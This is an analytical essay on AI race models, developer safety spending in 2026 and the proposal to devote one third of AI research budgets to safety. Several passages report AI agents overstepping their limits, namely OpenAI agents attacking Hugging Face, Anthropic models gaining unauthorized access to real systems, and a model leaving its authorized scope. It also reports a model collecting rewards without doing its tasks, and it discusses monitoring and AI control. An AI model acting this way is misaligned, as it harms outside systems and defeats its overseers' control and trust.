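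At a hazard of 5%, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. If both expect a race, they have about a 40% chance of disaster within ten years, and eventual disaster is certain. If both expect restraint, there is no risk. Both would prefer mutual restraint, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. They can sustain it if each threatens to race forever once the other starts racing. That threat is credible when the hazard is no higher than 10%, because racing is then the best response to a rival that races.

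Other strategies may be in equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh show, for example, that companies can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. When hazard is high, their results rule out a permanent race but don't prove that companies will always stay at the threshold.

Pacing also has to start early enough. Suppose the hazard is 5% and the two companies are level but already above the threshold. If they are less than 2.3 years' progress above it, they do better to pause until safety catches up. If they are further above it, catching up would take more than 4.6 years, and the companies would rather keep racing than give up that much growth while still exposed to the danger.

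### Faster safety progress

If safety advances faster, a company at the threshold gives up less growth by pacing. In the example, raising the speed of safety from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs to 1% and 4%, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 5%.

This works so well because the example assumes that the hazard jumps to 5% as soon as a company crosses the threshold. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold, fast safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because racing companies stay closer to the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the effect on growth is stronger, so faster safety progress still favors pacing. But it may never rule out racing, even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

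Their formulas imply that, in the example, when safety moves at half speed, racing is an equilibrium as long as each year's progress beyond the threshold adds no more than 4.3 percentage points to the annual hazard. As safety approaches full speed, that limit falls toward 1 percentage point but not below it. If each year's progress adds less than 1 point, the companies may keep racing however fast safety improves.

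Patience also helps safety when the hazard rises as developers advance. The worst dangers of the race then come late, and a company that discounts the future heavily gives them little weight.

### Models that rivals can't see

A company can secretly break an agreement to pace by keeping its newest models inside the company. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, and the rival learns of the capability only at deployment. In the example, a company that secretly races for a year gains a lead of half a year's progress, which it keeps even if its rival then races as well.

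The longest delay that still allows pacing depends on the hazard. In the example, it is 4.7 years at a hazard of 5% a year, but only 11 months at 3%, where pacing is barely better than racing. Above the 10% cutoff, pacing is possible with any delay. Companies may therefore gain from letting outsiders see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using evaluators who work inside the company, such as METR.

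This conclusion seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. But teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns how close its rival is can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival can respond to what it learns, and the prospect of that response keeps both companies from racing. Jensen and colleagues cite another model in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a fierce race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

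In the delay model, an unreleased AI model earns nothing and endangers nobody. The second assumption is doubtful, since AI agents can do harm while a company tests them or uses them for its own research. A company racing in secret would then face danger before its rival could respond. This would make cheating less attractive, but more dangerous if it happened.

### Deploying before a rival does

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* comes to a much more pessimistic conclusion. Two developers each decide whether to deploy a system that gives the first mover the whole market. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the leader gains V, and if it isn't, both developers lose D. Their expected payoffs are

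Leader: π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)·D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. The developer therefore prefers to lead whenever π·V is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

Suppose the prize is $200 billion, deployment costs $100 billion and is 90% likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would cost each developer $2 trillion. The leader expects to lose $120 billion, but the follower expects to lose $200 billion, so each developer tries to deploy first. If the cost of a catastrophe doubles, the expected losses rise to $320 billion and $400 billion, but leading is still better by $80 billion. The paper calls the conditions under which developers deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and this region grows as catastrophes become more costly.

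The argument assumes that if one developer waits, the other will deploy anyway. If neither deployed, neither would lose anything, which is better for both than any outcome above. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one company's restraint can lead the other to hold back too, so greater danger makes pacing easier to sustain. The preemption paper assumes that the race is already under way and contrasts this with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose beforehand whether to cooperate. That study found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a misaligned system is greater than the advantage of being first.

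The two models predict different reactions from developers to a serious accident short of catastrophe. In the preemption model, the accident may convince developers that D is larger, but they will race as before. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that convinced both companies that the hazard was higher could move them from racing to pacing. A slowdown after a real accident would favor Fudenberg and Koh's model only if new laws hadn't caused it.

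Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each developer thinks it is the more careful one, though at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose a developer in the example believes its own system is 90% safe and its rival's only 85%. Deploying first then appears to save it another $100 billion in expected losses from the rival's system, so it would deploy even if the prize were worth almost nothing.

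One of the two remedies the paper considers is to make a developer post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys a system without a safety certificate. For developers to decide in line with their joint interest, the expected penalty has to correspond to a loss of 2D. In the example, 2D is $4 trillion, far more than developers could post. Smaller collateral would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

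The other remedy is to share the prize, as in the agreement that Bova and colleagues analyze. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 40% of the prize would stop both developers from deploying until the prize reached $556 billion, the value at which deployment starts to benefit them jointly.

### What the race models leave out

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold moves at the same speed whatever the companies do. In the preemption model, the system becomes safer over time at a rate the developers can't change. So neither model can be used to work out how much a developer should spend on safety. Jensen and colleagues' model includes safety spending, but the developers choose the amount once and can't slow down in response to each other.

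In the pacing example, an agreement to pace would give companies a commercial reason, absent in a race, to pay for safety research. Suppose that this research could raise the threshold speed from 0.5 to 0.6. Pacing companies could then develop faster without added risk, and each company's value would rise from 13.3 to 14.3 years of profit. Racing companies would gain nothing, since their hazard is 5% however far they are above the threshold. Even under an agreement, each company would receive only half of the benefit, so neither would fund a project that cost it one and a half years of profit, although the pair would gain from it.

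The companies in the model also know exactly where the threshold is and how quickly the danger rises beyond it. Nobody can measure either for real AI systems. Two companies that wanted to pace could still end up in a race if one believed it was below the threshold but the other thought the first was cheating.

Fudenberg and Koh consider only two companies. With more companies, each would have to trust several rivals, and any one that kept racing could expose everyone to the hazard. Armstrong and colleagues allow for more teams and usually find that adding teams increases the risk. The preemption paper argues that its cancellation result holds for any number of developers, because all of them would suffer the same loss no matter who deployed first.

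None of these models includes the losses of people outside the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies lose only their future profits in a disaster, which is roughly what a company with limited liability would lose. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took some of society's losses into account.

The omission matters most when the hazard is low. At 1% a year, the companies in the example prefer racing because it makes each of them worth 3.3 more years of profit. If each earns $10 billion a year, the two together gain about $67 billion. If a disaster would cost everyone else $10 trillion, racing also imposes an expected loss of about $900 billion on the public, at the same 10% discount rate. Faster progress benefits customers too, but unless those benefits exceeded about $840 billion, society would be better off if the companies paced. They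 would not do so on their own, because at that hazard each company gains by racing whatever its rival does.

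## What developers spend and the proposal to require one third

Nobody can check the race models against real safety budgets, because developers publish almost nothing about what they spend. Anthropic appears to have disclosed the most. In September 2026 it released the share of its research compute that went to safety in a single week. Other evidence comes from the work that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed that year to make their systems safer. Both help in judging a well-known proposal that companies spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

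### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research compute to safety in a sample week, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. The week ran from July 13 to 20, and safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

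When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the true safety share may be higher. It also noted that some safety research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. But one week may not be typical, especially in a year when Anthropic moved many people between projects.

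Multiplying the share by Anthropic's research costs gives a rough dollar figure. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Tom's Hardware took the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 and subtracted the cost of serving customers and the most that free access could have cost. That left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Six percent of that is about $360 million in six months, or 2% of revenue, and 12% is about $710 million. Both figures assume the July week was typical of the preceding six months and that nearly all internal use was research.

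Salaries probably add much less than compute. The September 2025 headcount listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, who would cost $20 million over six months even at an assumed $1 million a year each. The company would need several hundred safety researchers at that salary for their pay to rival the cost of the compute.

Anthropic has not published a dollar figure for its safety spending. It left spending on safety research out of its draft prospectus and described the returns on its safety investments as unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In the draft, Anthropic also warned investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

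In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports the overhead of its new monitoring as 20% of the inference compute being monitored (compute used to run models rather than train them), not as a share of a total budget. If half of a developer's research compute were monitored inference, the monitoring would add 10% to its research compute. That is more than the entire share Anthropic reports for safety, so any comparison between the two companies depends on whether monitoring counts as safety spending.

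Outside estimates of safety spending mostly count things other than money. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety, but this leaves out unpublished work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls for better data on AI research, including how spending is split between capital and labor, and notes that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

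### What developers gave up in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Both companies then stopped some of their reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Anthropic had also taken some expensive measures earlier in the year.

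| Developer | Measure | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Froze changes to its RL training environments | About a month from April | Ended |
| Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | April to early summer | Most teams had finished by early summer |
| OpenAI | Paused RL training on models meant for release | Two weeks in summer | Ended before August 18 |
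| OpenAI | Held back its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | Restarted |
| Anthropic | Paused higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks in summer | Most had resumed by August 31 |
| OpenAI | Paused RL training and internal use of its frontier models | September 20 to October 1 | Ended |
| OpenAI | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | No new date announced in the September reports |

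OpenAI's summer pause did not cover all research, training or customer products, the company stressed in *pacing our model development*. OpenAI's *path to astra* says the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it restarted the large RL run in August. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that outside reviewers found in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

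The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra concerned a finished product. Reuters reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. After Anthropic's October filing, the blogger thezvi was looking ahead to a version 6.2 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so OpenAI may have skipped 6.1.

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. For comparison, Anthropic's accounts show that its research compute cost about $33 million a day in the first half of 2026. Leaving all of it idle for the lengths of the two pauses would waste $360 million in 11 days and $460 million in two weeks. OpenAI's budget may be larger, but it stopped only some of its work and could use many of the chips for something else. The lost time may matter more than the chips. Together,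 the pauses took 25 days, or 7% of a year, from the training they covered.

The cost of transferring engineers is easier to estimate. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic writes that the effort began in early April and that most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Three months of work by 150 engineers is about 38 person-years, nearly a year's work for the 40 safety researchers in the 2025 headcount. If each engineer costs $1 million a year, the transfer cost about $38 million. thezvi notes that Anthropic has about $6.6 million of annual revenue per employee, so the engineers' share of revenue for three months would be about $250 million. That probably overstates the loss, because most revenue came from existing products. But Anthropic's product teams also stopped developing most new features, which may have reduced future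 sales.

These engineers made up about 3% of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September. Axios reported the transfer alongside Anthropic's response to the July incidents in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), but the transfer began three months before those incidents. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure to attacks was growing faster than its defenses. It had also undone three days of training in February, after a model began collecting rewards without doing the assigned tasks. So at least one developer paid for some precautions before an incident forced it to.

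These measures are weak evidence of concern for the public, though. A developer that counted only its own losses would still want to stop attackers from stealing its models and its agents from damaging its systems. Dario Amodei has listed other costly choices, including the delay of Anthropic's Mythos model. He acknowledges that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

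Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the company's summer pause. She sees pacing as allowing "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than as a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes her but doubts that market pressure will let developers take that time, and it lists several senior safety staff who had recently left OpenAI. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its own pledge to pause, as Axios noted in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Nothing in 2026 committed either company to spending more on safety once the immediate danger had passed.

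### The one-third proposal

In a paper posted in October 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and 23 other researchers call on major technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use.

They argue that many safety problems won't disappear as models get bigger and therefore need their own research, and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They don't derive the one-third figure from a calculation. They describe it as comparable to the funding for capabilities, which is true only if roughly another third goes to neither safety nor capabilities.

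The definition of safety covers oversight, robustness, interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities and defenses against misuse, but also reducing bias and representing the values of different populations. A developer could spend a lot on some of these areas without doing much about catastrophic risk.

Raising safety's share of Anthropic's research compute from 6% to one third would multiply its safety compute by about 5.6. At the spending rate of early 2026, that means $2 billion every six months instead of $360 million. The compute left for other research would fall by 29%. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan (2026) assumes in a worked scenario in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, capability research would be about 16% slower.

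Gan asks whether extra safety compute should come from capability research or from customers. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the point at which research chips become free to serve customers. Taking it from customers avoids these delays, but each further cut hurts them more. In Gan's baseline, it is better to take the compute from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of all compute once the research was finished. Capability research becomes the better source when research takes more than 64% of compute to begin with. Anthropic uses at least 73% of its compute for things other than serving paying customers, so by Gan's calculation the extra safety compute should come from capability research, as a rule about research budgets would also require.

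### The best split of a budget

A simple model gives the share a developer would choose for itself. Suppose it has a fixed budget to divide between safety, S, and capabilities, K. The company is worth V(K) if no catastrophe happens and nothing if one does. The probability of catastrophe is d(S), so the company maximizes

(1 − d(S))·V(K)

Moving a dollar to safety raises the chance that the company survives but lowers what it is worth if it does. At the best split, the gain and the loss are equal:

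−d′(S)·V(K) = (1 − d(S))·V′(K)

Let e be the elasticity of risk, and let v be the percentage by which the company's value rises when capability spending rises by 1%. Then −d′(S) is e·d/S and V′(K) is v·V/K. Substituting these and rearranging gives

S/K = e·d/((1 − d)·v)

The developer should spend more on safety when the remaining risk is high and safety work is effective, and less when capability spending adds a lot to its value. If we assume d is 10%, e is 0.3 and v is 0.5, the ratio is 0.03/0.45, or 0.067, which makes safety about 6% of the total budget. This matches Anthropic's 6% by coincidence and doesn't show that Anthropic's share is the most profitable one.

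If a catastrophe would also cost outsiders a fixed sum equal to nine times the company's value, the loss that safety spending prevents is ten times as large. With d and e held fixed, the ratio rises to 0.67 and the best share to 40%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best share for the company | Best share counting outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 40% |
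| Remaining risk of 1% | 0.6% | 6% |
| Remaining risk of 30% | 20% | 72% |
| Elasticity of risk of 0.07 | 1.5% | 13% |
| Value rises in proportion to capability spending (v = 1) | 3% | 25% |

Hazem's estimate implies an elasticity of 0.07. In every row, the company wants a much smaller share than society does. With e and v unchanged, the remaining risk would have to be 45% for the company to choose one third on its own.

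The 40% is too high in one respect. If the developer spent six times as much on safety, the risk would fall below 10%, and a lower risk justifies less spending. If the elasticity stays at 0.3 along the whole curve, society's best share is about 31%, which leaves a risk of 6.2%. One third is close to the best share on these assumptions, but a different guess about any of the inputs could easily move the answer to 10% or 60%.

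The model also assumes that capability spending adds no risk. If instead a 1% increase in capability spending raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.3%, with everything else unchanged, the best safety share for the company rises only slightly, to 7%. The best share when outsiders are counted rises from 40% to 67%, because each dollar moved from capabilities to safety also reduces the risk that capability spending adds.

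### When a fixed share is a good rule

In the formula, the best ratio of safety to capability spending doesn't depend on the size of the budget. A developer that doubles its budget should therefore double its safety spending, as long as d, e and v stay the same. This is plausible if more capable models add about as much danger as the larger safety budget removes. If the danger grows faster, a share that was right at first will become too small.

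A fixed share also means that safety teams don't have to keep bargaining for resources, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did every quarter. Gan finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm in his simulations, unless safety work also advances capability. He still recommends using more of the safety compute early, relative to what customers receive, because safety knowledge gained early reduces the risk at every later stage.

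The rule suits some developers better than others, since companies of the same size can pose very different risks. An immediate increase could also waste money, since a safety team can't find within a year the experienced supervisors needed for five times as much research. Public funders may find the rule easier to follow because they can pay for work that all developers share and have less to gain from disguising capability research as safety.

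### Relabelling

A developer that dislikes the rule can comply by relabeling other research as safety. If it spends 6% of its research budget on safety and relabels another 27%, it can report one third without reducing the risk.

The model can be used to estimate how strong the temptation to fake an increase in safety spending would be. Take a company worth $1 trillion if it avoids catastrophe, under the assumptions above. Genuinely raising its safety share from 6% to a third cuts the risk from 10% to 6.1%, but lowers the company's value if it survives by 16%. Its expected value falls by about $108 billion, a loss it could avoid by faking the increase. Outsiders' expected loss falls by about $355 billion, so the increase is well worth making for society.

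Much of the work is hard to classify as safety or capability research, even in good faith. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of the training environments it was using, including broken tasks and rewards for cheating. Fixing these problems makes a model less likely to cheat, but it also makes the training better at teaching useful skills. Anthropic's current method would count such work as capability research if it helped both aims equally. Under a one-third rule, every developer would have a reason to count it as safety.

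Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose an audit in which developers would log each job their chips run, with the hours used, the type of work, the model and the user. The jobs would then be sorted into capability research and everything else, and the company would publish the totals. Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could withstand a developer trying to cheat, but they believe additional measures could keep the error at around 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, it is more than the roughly 4% that Anthropic's safety research used in July, on the estimate above. An error of that size would still be small enough to expose a company that claimed to use a third of its compute for safety but actually used a twentieth.

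Outsiders can already detect large amounts of compute, and cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one. Gan points out that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder. A developer could also fill the quota with compute-heavy projects that teach it little, and an audit of chip hours would count those projects in full.

### Safety gained per unit of usefulness lost

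Another approach compares safety measures directly, regardless of their share of the budget. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Usefulness can mean how fast the developer makes progress, in which case a measure that slows all its work by 20% reduces usefulness by 20%. The developer gets the most safety by choosing the measures that reduce risk most for each unit of usefulness lost.

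Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving up another 1% of usefulness would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points through research, 0.2 through delay and 0.3 through monitoring. Moving 1% from research to monitoring would then lower the risk by 0.2 points with no further loss of usefulness. As with compute and researchers, the developer should keep moving effort between the three until giving up another 1% would reduce the risk equally through each. A research quota can prevent this by making the developer keep spending on research even when monitoring or a pause would reduce the risk more. OpenAI's 25 days of paused training would not have counted toward such a quota.

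Redwood thinks this approach works when the developer shares the concerns of the people asking for safety but is under pressure from rivals. It also works when employees who understand the risks can bargain with the company, for example by threatening to quit, and choose which measures to ask for. It fails when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or staff who know less about the risks. The company will choose whatever satisfies those people at the lowest cost, which may do little for safety.

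A legal limit on the yearly risk of catastrophe would, in principle, push developers toward the most efficient measures. Redwood doubts such a limit would work. It expects developers to impose risks of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, which regulators would consider insane if they believed the numbers. It therefore suspects that any assessment showing a developer below the limit would be wrong.

The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on how far outsiders can trust the developer. A company that sincerely wants to reduce risk will do better by comparing measures than by following a quota. For a company that doesn't, Redwood favors measures that work anyway and that outsiders can test, such as AI control. An auditor can stage an attack on a monitoring system and see whether the system catches it, but it is much harder to test whether spending a third of the research budget on safety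 has made a model safer.
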